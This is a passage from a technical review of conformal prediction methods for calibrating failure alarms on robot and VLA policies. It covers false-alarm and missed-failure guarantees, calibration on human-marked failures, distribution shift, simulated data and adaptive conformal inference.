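The balanced accuracies for FAIL-Detect are averages of the best score in each setting, which a user could not have picked in advance. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 76% would have caught 57% of failures.

None of these studies measured the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm. The FAIL-Detect and FIPER studies timed alarms from the start of the rollout. Ward and colleagues did not time them. They show one run in which the score rose before the cable fell, but one run is not enough to establish how much warning a user can expect.

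### Did false alarms stay within the target?

The false-alarm rate stayed within the target only in the cable test. FAIL-Detect's worst results came when Xu and colleagues calibrated the detectors under normal conditions and tested them with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. The robot sometimes succeeded, but more slowly and with more jitter, and most detectors flagged nearly every run. Calibrating on successful runs from each new setting helped.

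Xu and colleagues suggest that these clumsy successes should perhaps count as failures. A user may have good reasons to define success that strictly, but has to do so before calibration, because relabelling flagged successes afterwards would make any alarm look accurate.

The real-robot bands were also built from few rollouts. Five of the eight had fewer than 19 successes in group B, so no finite band could guarantee a 5% rate for them. With 12 successes, the lowest rate a finite band can guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7%. Even the bands with 23 successes don't guarantee 5% if $h$ is the plain 95% quantile that the paper describes, because that is the 22nd of 23 values, which guarantees only 8.3%. Varying the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot, because with so few rollouts several targets select the same value.

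The observed rate was 16%, about three times FIPER's average target of 5.5%. The study attributes the excess mainly to testing under altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. All 40 real test rollouts and 70% of the simulated ones were run under such conditions. Reusing the training rollouts for calibration probably contributed too. On the real tasks, an even split of ten rollouts would leave five in group B, and the lowest rate that five rollouts can guarantee is 16.7%.

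The study's headline results use a different threshold, set separately at each time step. This threshold caught 91% of failures and raised its alarms after 30% of the maximum length, but it flagged 35% of successes and has no guarantee for the whole rollout. Its balanced accuracy is 78%, the same as with the conformal band, so it catches failures sooner and more often only by raising more false alarms.

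A user without demonstrations can still train a density score, such as logpZO, on successful rollouts. In the same experiments, logpZO trained this way and used with a constant conformal threshold caught 55% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. FIPER's two scores with the conformal band caught 72% of failures at the same false-alarm rate.

In the cable test, Ward and colleagues randomly split 14 successful runs into equal calibration and test sets 32 times. If the threshold is the highest of the seven calibration scores, the rank argument gives an average false-alarm rate of 12.5%, close to the observed 12.1%. The observed rate varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

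A purely random score raised false alarms in 44.7% of successful runs, although the rank argument gives 12.5% for any score. Ward and colleagues attribute mismatches of this kind to the small number of runs. But random halves of one list are exchangeable, so a small sample can hardly explain such a high average over 32 splits. The procedure probably departed from the rank formula.

### Calibrating on failures

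Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate alarms on unsafe situations for a driver-warning system and a robot gripper. In the driving system, a model predicts how nearby vehicles will move, and the score reflects how close they will come. The user collects $m$ situations that became unsafe, and the system warns the driver unless a new score indicates less danger than nearly all of the $m$ scores from those situations.

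For a chosen level $\epsilon$, Luo and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{no warning} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \epsilon + \frac{1}{m+1} .$$

The last term allows for rounding. With $m = 19$ and $\epsilon = 5\%$, the rank argument gives exactly 5%. Any score from a frozen policy could replace the traffic prediction.

A poor score now leads to many false alarms. In the earlier illustration with two normal distributions, a score with an AUC of 78% caught only 29% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the user instead requires a missed-failure rate of 5%, the same score raises false alarms in 71% of successes. Keeping both error rates at 5% requires an AUC of 99%, well above most of the values researchers have reported for robot policies.

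Too few failures also lead to false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning rule based only on the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least

$$1 - (m+1)\,\epsilon .$$

With nine failures and a 5% target, the system must warn unconditionally half the time. A new failure can fall in any of ten rank positions relative to those nine, and a rule that is ever silent misses at least one position, or 10% of failures. Applying that rule only half the time, and always warning otherwise, halves the miss rate to 5%. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 failures for a 5% target, and most of their experiments used about 50. In many of their set-ups, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

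They contrast this average guarantee with one that holds with high confidence for one particular calibration set. By their analysis, the high-confidence guarantee needs a number of failures proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, which their formula puts at about 600 for a 5% rate with 95% confidence. The number is this large because they use a general-purpose inequality. If the threshold is set just below the lowest failure score, 59 independent failures are enough, the same number as for false alarms. High confidence therefore takes about three times as many failures as an average guarantee, rather than the thirty times their formula implies.

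An average guarantee also allows misses to occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to one driver, who rarely faces more than one imminent collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many warnings fail at once. In their tests on two driving datasets, misses were not strongly correlated.

### Letting a person mark the failures

Many failures are easier to recognise than to define, so in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe. The state at that moment is an error state. From $N$ error states $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the method builds a region of suspicious states that should contain a share $1-\epsilon$ of future errors.

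It first computes each error state's distance to its nearest neighbour among the others,

$$a_i = \min_{j \ne i} d(x_j, x_i) ,$$

and sets the radius $r$ to the $k$-th smallest of these distances, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. The region consists of a ball of radius $r$ around every error state, and the alarm sounds when the robot enters it.

The method uses every error state both to shape the region and to calibrate it. This reuse would normally break the guarantee, but here the guarantee still holds. If we add a new error state to the list and recompute all the nearest-neighbour distances, the $N+1$ distances are exchangeable, and each of the original $N$ has either stayed the same or shrunk. A radius computed from the original distances is therefore at least as large as the rank argument requires.

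Using the same failures for both training and calibration helps when failures are scarce. With 25 failures, the method can guarantee a missed-failure rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. Feldman and colleagues compared it with a random forest, but they had to set aside 10 of the 25 failures to calibrate the forest, so the lowest rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. Both methods detected failures about equally well.

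A refined version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms without affecting the bound. Feldman and colleagues tested it in simulation on a drone that collided with unknown obstacles in 52% of its flights. Calibrated on 25 collisions with $\epsilon = 20\%$, the alarm stopped the drone before any collision in 50 test flights, though it necessarily sounded often.

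They also tested a neural-network policy that steers a drone through a gate using camera images. One author watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. Each test used 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones. The average missed-failure rate stayed below the target for every image encoding, and simple image compression gave fewer false alarms than a large pretrained vision model.

The guarantee holds for any encoding that is not fitted to the error states. A frozen policy's own encoder meets this condition because its training ended before the user collected any failures. A user with only the base policy can therefore apply the method, provided the policy's maker gives access to the encoder.

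Under this guarantee, an alarm counts as successful even if it sounds at the moment the person would have stopped the robot. The alarm gives early warning only if the person stops the robot early or the user marks a state several steps before each failure. If the person stops the robot early, the bound applies to the person's judgement and not to collisions, because some of the stopped flights might have ended well.

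### When the failures change

The conditions of use may produce different failures from those in the calibration set. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. Feldman and colleagues state that the probability of an alarm at a new error is then at least

$$1 - \epsilon - \frac{N}{N+1} \big( 2d - d^2 \big) .$$

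(The published inequality points the other way, but their text and experiments treat the expression as a lower bound.)

A simpler argument usually gives a better bound. Once the calibration failures have fixed the region, its probability differs by at most $d$ between the two distributions, so the probability of an alarm is at least $1-\epsilon-d$. For $N = 25$, $\epsilon = 5\%$ and $d = 10\%$, this bound is 85%, while the published formula gives 76.7%.

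Only changes in the failures affect $d$. If the robot starts further from the obstacles but still collides with them in the same way, $d$ stays near zero. If the kinds of failure stay the same and only their proportions change, $d$ is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in those proportions. For example, if two failure types go from 50% each to 90% and 10%, then $d \le 40\%$.

This worst case can be far too pessimistic. In an experiment by Feldman and colleagues, covering every kind of failure in the calibration set mattered more than matching their frequencies. They varied how often the drone started on each side of a room, which changed the mix of obstacles it hit. When the calibration set had collisions from both sides, even in a ratio of one to three, the missed-failure rate stayed near 5% for every mix. When it had collisions from only one side, the rate rose steeply as the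 other side became more common.

### What failures cost

Rollouts for failure calibration have to run without the alarm intervening, so the robot may break things, and someone has to reset the scene. The table shows how many attempts calibration can take, using failure rates measured by Xu and colleagues and by Feldman and colleagues. The last two columns give the expected number of attempts needed to collect enough failures for a 5% missed-failure rate, which takes 19 failures if the rate has to hold on average over calibration sets and 59 if it has to hold with 95% confidence.

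| Policy and task | Failure rate | Attempts for 19 failures | Attempts for 59 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone among unknown obstacles (simulated) | 52% | 37 | 113 |
| Assembling a tool frame (simulated) | 23% | 83 | 257 |
| Cleaning up a spill (real) | 18% | 106 | 328 |
| Folding a towel (real) | 4% | 475 | 1,475 |
| Moving a can (simulated) | 2% | 950 | 2,950 |

At two minutes per attempt, 475 towel foldings take about 16 hours and 1,475 take about 49. The user needs additional failures to train a probe like SAFE's. Collecting attempts is much faster for tasks that reset themselves. Xu and colleagues cite a robot that collected about 2,000 short attempts in roughly two hours.

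Simulation avoids the damage, but the guarantee carries over only if simulated failures resemble real ones. Provoking failures with disturbances takes fewer attempts but has a similar drawback, because a guarantee calibrated on cups dropped after a push does not cover cups that the policy drops by itself.

A different target can reduce the cost considerably. Often the user cares most about the share of all attempts that fail without an alarm. If the policy fails at rate $\beta$ and the alarm misses at most a share $\epsilon$ of failures, Feldman and colleagues note that this share is at most $\epsilon\beta$. To keep it below $\eta$, the user can set $\epsilon = \eta/\beta$. This requires at least $\beta/\eta - 1$ failures, which take on average

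$$\frac{\beta/\eta - 1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{1}{\beta}$$

attempts. For $\eta = 1\%$ the number is always below 100, however reliable the policy is. The towel-folding policy would need only three failures, or about 75 attempts, because its alarm may miss a quarter of them.

The guarantee is again only an average over calibration sets, and with only three failures, the miss rate can vary widely from one set to another. If the threshold lies just below the lowest of three failure scores, one user in eight will get an alarm that misses more than half of all failures. The user also has to estimate $\beta$, and an estimate that is too low makes the alarm too lenient.

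## What survives when calibration data come from other conditions?

A user who wants to avoid collecting new calibration rollouts at every site may set the alarm's threshold in advance, using rollouts from another task, another building or a simulator. These rollouts are generally not exchangeable with those from deployment, so the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the conditions differ.

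### How much coverage a shift can cost

The basic bound again uses the total variation distance $d$, here between the score distributions of successful rollouts under the calibration conditions and under the new conditions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

As with changed failures, the probability of an alarm can shift by at most $d$ once calibration has fixed the threshold $\hat q$. Averaging over calibration sets gives

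$$P\big(S_{\text{new}} \le \hat q\,\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - d .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $d = 0.2$, coverage is at least 75%, so up to 25% of successful rollouts may set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate can come close to this limit. Suppose a fifth of the successes in a new building happen on a reflective floor that pushes the score above every earlier score, while scores for the rest are distributed as before. The false-alarm rate is then $20\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 24\%$.

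This bound appears as a remark in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). The paper's main theorem lets each calibration rollout have its own distance from the new one. If all the rollouts are independent and all the distances equal $d$, the theorem allows a loss of almost $2d - d^2$, which is 36 percentage points in the example. Feldman and colleagues use this looser form for changed failures.

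If scores at the new site are generally lower, false alarms become rarer, but the alarm may miss more failures. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether false alarms will become rarer or more common.

The distance between the score distributions matters more than the distance between the distributions of raw observations. If a wall is repainted, every new image can be distinguished from every old one, so the distance between the image distributions is 1 and a bound based on it guarantees nothing. But if the policy moves as before and the score uses only its actions, the distance between the score distributions is zero and the guarantee still holds in full.

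Using data from other places can leave coverage well below its target. In one test, Barber and colleagues predicted changes in the Democratic vote across US counties, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to make predictions for the other 1,957. Standard conformal intervals with a 90% target covered only 74% of the outcomes.

### Why the distance stays unknown

Rollouts from the old conditions are compatible with any value of $d$, because they contain no information about the new conditions. Unlabelled rollouts at the new site help only partly, because they don't show which scores come from successes and which from failures.

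With labels, the user can compare the two score distributions, but this takes more data than calibration does. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 100 independent successes let the user estimate the proportion of scores below every threshold only to within 13.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Nineteen of those successes would be enough to calibrate a new alarm at 5%, without measuring the distance between the distributions.

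A user with too few local rollouts can combine them with borrowed ones. Barber and colleagues allow any weights between 0 and 1, provided the user fixes them beforehand. Say there are 10 local successes with weight 1 and 90 borrowed ones with weight 0.1. The new rollout also counts with weight 1, so the total is 20, just enough for a finite threshold at 5%. The borrowed rollouts make up 45% of that total, and for independent data the false-alarm rate is at most

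$$5\% + 0.45\,(2d - d^2) .$$

With the borrowed data, the guaranteed upper bound is 21.2% for $d = 0.2$. The 10 local successes alone give a bound of 9.1%, so adding the borrowed data improves the guarantee only if $d$ is below about 0.047.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

A stronger correction is possible if the user knows what has changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that new situations occur with different frequencies but that each situation leads to the same outcomes as before. For a robot, let $x$ describe the start of a rollout, such as the object and its position. The weight of a situation is its likelihood ratio,

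$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)} .$$

When a new rollout starts at $x$, calibration rollout $i$ receives the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)} .$$

The new rollout gets the remaining share, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, and its score counts as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach $1-\alpha$. If the weights are correct, coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$ on average over the new situations.

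The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, which helps with an alarm calibrated on successes. Keeping only the successes changes how common each situation is, but if the chance of success in each situation is the same at both sites, the ratio of a situation's frequency at the new site to its frequency at the old one changes only by a constant factor. The user can therefore estimate the weights from all starting situations at the new site, without knowing which attempts succeeded.

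Suppose the calibration set has 40 successes with plastic cups and 10 with glass cups, but four fifths of the successes at the new site will involve glass. Each plastic cup then has weight $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and each glass cup has weight $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The calibration weights add up to 50, so a new glass cup has $4/54$, or 7.4%, of the total weight. Because this exceeds 5%, the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm never sounds for glass cups. With 80 plastic and 20 glass successes, the share falls to $4/104$, or 3.8%, and the alarm can sound for glass cups again.

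A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration rollouts is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} ,$$

which gives about 31 for those 100 successes. For two kinds of cup, separate thresholds would do the same job without any weights. Weighting becomes useful when situations vary continuously, as positions on a table do.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They created an artificial shift by changing how often different inputs appeared, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. With a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the outcomes, and intervals with the correct weights covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift. Ordinary calibration on only $\hat n$ points showed almost the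 same variation, so the smaller effective sample explains the increase.

In practice the user has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier assigns an input probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Weights from two such classifiers gave 91.0% coverage in the same test. One of them, a random forest, sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which would have made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99.

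Camera images make this problem much worse. If the new building has a different wall colour, a good classifier can tell every new image from the calibration images, and no calibration image can plausibly stand in for a new one. If the change comes from a simpler variable, such as a person's ancestry in a genetic study, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest that the user needs only that variable's likelihood ratio. For a robot, the variable could be the object's position, if everything else about the images stays the same for a given position.

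Weighting doesn't help when the same input leads to a different result in the new conditions. The invisible film of oil on the glazed cup doesn't change the images, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays the same. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) similarly object to assuming that only the inputs change, which they consider no more plausible than other changes, especially where unobserved factors affect the outcome.

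### Allowing for every shift up to a chosen size

Their own method protects against all distributions within a "ball" around the calibration distribution. The user chooses a measure of difference and a radius $\rho$, and the method sets the threshold high enough for the worst distribution inside. If total variation is the measure, the robust threshold is the calibration score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\rho) \rceil .$$

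This simply adds the possible loss of coverage to the target in advance. The threshold is finite only if $\rho$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and the user has enough rollouts:

| Assumed radius $\rho$ | Coverage needed in the old conditions | Minimum successes for a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 1% | 96% | 24 |
| 3% | 98% | 49 |
| 4% | 99% | 99 |
| 5% or more | 100% | no number is enough |

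An alarm that must tolerate the earlier example's distance of 0.2 therefore cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of 20% or less.

Cauchois and colleagues also use a less strict measure of difference, the chi-square divergence, which is half the average squared deviation of the likelihood ratio from 1. Suppose half of all successful rollouts are of kinds that become 40% more common, and the other half are of kinds that become 40% rarer. The total variation distance is 0.2 and the chi-square divergence is 0.08. A chi-square ball of that radius requires 98.99% coverage in the old conditions, which 99 successes can provide. The threshold stays finite because the ball excludes conditions that produce scores that could not occur during calibration. The reflective floor produces such scores, so it lies outside every chi-square ball. The choice of measure is therefore as much an assumption as the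 choice of radius.

The user is responsible for both choices. The theorem holds only if the true shift is no larger than $\rho$, and Cauchois and colleagues call their own procedure for estimating plausible shifts heuristic. There is reason to expect some shift even in careful work. When other researchers rebuilt two standard image-recognition test sets using the original procedures, models' accuracy fell from the published figures by 3 to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

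*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to systems calibrated in a simulator. In one example, an aircraft must stay above 60 feet for 105 time steps. After 100 steps, a neural network predicts the last five, and calibration on 2,000 simulated flights gives a bound on how far the true height may fall below the prediction. The test flights had more noise than the calibration flights. For a target of 80% and a radius of 0.142, the method needs 94.2% coverage in the calibration conditions. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust version reached the 80% target.

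The "deployed" flights in this example were also simulated, so data from the new conditions were available. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the radius is often unknown beforehand and treat it as a setting that makes the method more cautious, as engineers do in robust control.

A ball of distributions that covers every kind of change can be needlessly large. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them. Unlabelled data can reveal the first kind, but the second still requires an assumed limit on its size.

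### Calibrating on deliberately varied conditions

Instead of assuming a limit, a user can try to include the likely changes in the calibration set. Failure detectors for VLAs already rely on data from other tasks. For example, *SAFE* sets its threshold on tasks from its probe's training set and applies it to new tasks. The scores also get worse on new tasks, though to different degrees. The average AUC of SAFE's best probe fell from 81.4% on familiar tasks to 78.0% on new ones. The AUC for Mahalanobis distance to stored activations fell from 80.3% to 67.5%, while the AUC for consistency between successive action chunks, which uses no stored rollouts, fell only from 74.2% to 73.7%.

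In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extend this detector with contrast sets. They make small changes to a known task, run the frozen VLA again and label the result. In simulation, they add irrelevant objects to the scene or reword the instruction in three ways. On a real arm, they also use cluttered backgrounds, new objects and combinations of visual and verbal changes. They add these rollouts to the original ones to train the probe, set the threshold, or both. To avoid near-duplicates in the simulated training data, they reject a rollout if the gripper's path is too similar to one already accepted.

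The simulated tests used 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with further kinds of change. The real tests included new tasks, lighting and starting positions. Rajaprakash and colleagues first had to fine-tune π0 on 20 demonstrations because the released version never succeeded in their set-up, which left no successes for calibration.

Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. A perfect alarm scores 1. The table gives F1 at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, with contrast sets used for both training and calibration.

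| Policy and test | Original rollouts only | With contrast sets | Alarm in every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Contrast sets improved F1 in all four cases. On the real arm, however, more than half of the rollouts failed, so a useless alarm that sounds in every rollout would have scored higher than the detectors, which missed many failures. For π0, an F1 of 0.30 corresponds to catching roughly 18% to 31% of failures.

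The published results also imply a minimum false-alarm rate. Rajaprakash and colleagues plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate and report the area under this curve up to each value of $\alpha$. No detector catches more than 100% of failures, so the false-alarm rate is at least as large as the area. For OpenVLA with contrast sets, the area at $\alpha = 20\%$ is 0.313, so at least 31% of successful rollouts set off the alarm. For π0 in simulation, the area and F1 together put the rate between 14% and about 20%, in line with the target.

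The improvement is therefore empirical, and Rajaprakash and colleagues state that the method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts. A limited guarantee is possible, but only for conditions that the calibration set includes. For π0 in simulation, the calibration set contained 45 original and 53 contrast-set successes. With a single threshold at $\alpha = 10\%$, a new success from the contrast conditions triggers an alarm only if its score is among the 9 highest when ranked with the 53 contrast-set scores. If the new success is exchangeable with those 53, the probability of an alarm is at most 9/54, or about 16.7%.

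Adding more kinds of change did not reliably help. F1 was generally lower when Rajaprakash and colleagues used sets with varied lighting, table surfaces and grammatical forms than when they used only irrelevant objects and reworded instructions.

They also trained a probe entirely in simulation and calibrated it on real contrast-set rollouts. Averaged over many values of $\alpha$, its F1 for π0 on the real arm was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real data. Calibration still needed real rollouts with known outcomes.

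### Simulated rollouts with a few real ones as a check

A small real sample can also correct a large simulated one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for a policy's success rate, using a technique called prediction-powered inference. The user runs $n$ real trials and recreates each of them in the simulator, then simulates $N$ further trials. With $Y_i$ for a real outcome and $f$ for a simulated one (1 for success, 0 for failure), the basic estimate is

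$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i) .$$

The second term removes the simulator's average error, so the estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is too optimistic. The estimate is more precise when paired outcomes agree more often. Suppose a policy succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials, in 35 of the 50 simulated copies of those trials, and in 70% of 1,000 further simulations. The estimate is 60%, the same as from the real trials alone. Under the usual normal approximation, the real trials alone give a margin of error of 13.6 percentage points. If 43 of the 50 pairs agree, adding the simulations reduces the margin to 10.4 points. If only 33 agree, adding them increases it to 16.2 points, so the user would do better to use only the real trials.

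This gives a confidence interval for average performance, not an alarm threshold. For thresholds, Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, match the quantiles of a few real scores to those of many synthetic ones. They prove finite-sample coverage guarantees without assuming that the two distributions are similar. When the scores match well, the prediction sets are much smaller than those from scarce real data alone. They tested the method on images and tabular data, not robots. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a prediction set from the real data with one from the pooled real and synthetic data.

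A robot alarm can apply the same idea using 9 real successes and a large number of simulated ones. Its threshold is either the highest real score or the simulated threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, whichever is higher. The false-alarm rate is then at most 10% however bad the simulator is, and at most 5% if simulated and real scores have the same distribution. A poor simulator can still push the threshold so high that the alarm almost never sounds.

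The construction saves more effort when the user wants to limit missed failures. The user then takes the lower of two thresholds, one from simulated failures and one just below the lowest score among 9 real failures. The missed-failure rate is at most 10% in any case, and at most 5% if the simulated failures are realistic. The towel-folding policy fails in 4% of attempts, so collecting 9 real failures takes about 225 attempts. A 5% guarantee from real data alone requires 19 failures, which take about 475 attempts.

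## Can the robot recalibrate while it works?

Fixed corrections for a shift require the user to know, or at least limit, what will change. A robot that finds out after each prediction whether the prediction was right can adjust its threshold while it works. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) showed that adjusting a single number can bring the long-run error rate to its target for any sequence of data, without assuming exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) is also the only method here that can start without a calibration set.

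### One number that moves after every prediction

At step $t$ the robot forms a prediction set from the scores it has collected so far, using a working error level $\alpha_t$ in place of the fixed target $\alpha$. Then the true outcome arrives. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

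where $\gamma$ is a step size. A lower level gives a larger, more cautious set. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, each error lowers the level by 0.009 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.001, so one error in ten steps leaves it where it was.

The proof has two steps. By convention, the set contains every outcome when the level is below 0 and no outcome when it is above 1. Below 0 an error is therefore impossible and the level must rise, while above 1 an error is certain and it must fall. A single update moves it by less than $\gamma$, so it always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates and rearranging gives

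$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T} .$$

The numerator is bounded and the denominator grows with $T$, which yields

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T} .$$

The argument doesn't rely on any property of the data, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The bound also doesn't depend on good initial scores, so the calibration set is optional.

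With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the bound is $91/T$. The average error rate may differ from the target by up to 0.091 after 1,000 steps and up to 0.0091 after 10,000. With a 10% target, the average over the first 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 0.9% to 19.1%.

The upper end of that range is too pessimistic, because most of the published margin covers the harmless case of too few errors. The error rate exceeds the target only if the level ends below its starting value, and the level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below $-0.01$. The error rate therefore exceeds the target by at most $0.11/(0.01\,T) = 11/T$, so it is at most 11.1% after 1,000 steps.

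Gibbs and Candès tried ACI on daily stock-price volatility for 12 companies, with a 90% coverage target. They show four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those stocks, ACI's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if errors were independent and occurred 10% of the time.

### What a long-run average permits

A useless procedure can meet the same guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" that ignores the data and outputs only unlimited and empty sets. For a 10% target, it outputs nine unlimited sets and then one empty set, so its error rate is exactly 10% after every cycle. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar example. Meeting the long-run error rate therefore doesn't guarantee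 that a method's sets are informative, or that they are reliable at any particular moment, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out.

A more serious problem for a robot is that errors can cluster at dangerous moments. Suppose that every 100-step task has 10 steps of contact with a fragile object, and that the prediction set misses at all 10 and at none of the others. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the 90 correct steps raise the level by 0.09 and the 10 errors lower it by 0.09. The level returns to its starting value, so the pattern can repeat forever at an error rate of exactly 10%. Ordinary conformal prediction behaves better if the data are exchangeable, as it assumes, and each new example joins the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss the result that errors at different steps are then independent.

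A larger $\gamma$ makes the level react faster to contact but also swing more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it gave fairly stable levels that still adapted to shifts.

A long-run guarantee this strict makes some instability unavoidable. Over 10,000 steps of independent data, a perfectly calibrated threshold makes 1,000 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 30, so about a third of the time it makes more than 1,011. ACI with the settings above never exceeds 1,011, so it must sometimes move away from the correct threshold to compensate for an excess of errors that occurred by chance.

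*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when a long-run coverage guarantee makes the threshold less accurate. It considers methods whose error rate after $T$ steps must lie within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of the target for every possible data sequence. Up to $\beta = 1/2$, a method can meet this requirement and still track the correct threshold on independent data at the same rate as split conformal prediction. For larger $\beta$, some extra inaccuracy is unavoidable, and ACI with a constant step size has $\beta = 1$, the strictest case. The paper's alternative uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the error count is about to leave the permitted range. With a 10% error target, $\beta = 1/2$ and $\kappa = 1$, that range after 10,000 steps is 900 to 1,100 errors, so the method would rarely override the threshold on well-behaved data.

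A user might instead want the error count never to exceed its target. According to *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026), this can require larger prediction sets even when every prediction has exactly the right error probability.

### Feedback from the robot's own sensors

Each update also depends on whether the last prediction was right. This is easy to check when the robot predicts something it will soon observe. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used such predictions to switch between two trained driving policies, a safe one and a fast one.

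In their simulated four-lane highway, a network forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps ahead. A few moments later the car can measure the true distance. The method then adjusts the threshold $q_t$ directly,

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

which has a similar long-run bound, $(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$ for scores between 0 and $B$. The car switches to the safe policy when the forecast closeness plus $q_t$ exceeds a limit set by hand.

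Huang and colleagues trained everything at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then raised the maximum speed. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, and the table gives averages over 500 runs.

| Permitted speed (m/s) | Fast policy alone | Switching between policies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 20 to 40 | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
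| 20 to 50 | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

The switching car drove much more slowly, which explains part of the difference. In a fairer comparison that varied the switching limit, the car drove faster with this method than with five alternatives at the same collision frequency. Huang and colleagues also trained policies that received $q_t$ as an extra input. These collided sooner than the switching car, probably because $q_t$ was always small during training, so the policies never learned how to act when it was large.

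They also tested the switching method on a four-legged robot that estimates its position from a camera. The robot slowed down when it predicted that it would lose track of its position, and coverage stayed above the 80% target. Over three runs of each path, it generally followed the path more accurately than a version without $q_t$ but usually took slightly longer.

The guarantee applies to the forecasts and does not cover collisions. Huang and colleagues also assume that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that enough cautious behaviour brings the forecast error rate below the target. A safe policy that drives into situations its forecaster can't handle would break this assumption.

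### Feedback from a person

Feedback is harder to get when the correct answer is what a person intends. In *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), a person steers a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick, and a network guesses the seven joint velocities the person intends. The network also outputs an interval for each velocity, which ACI with $\gamma = 0.005$ widens or narrows.

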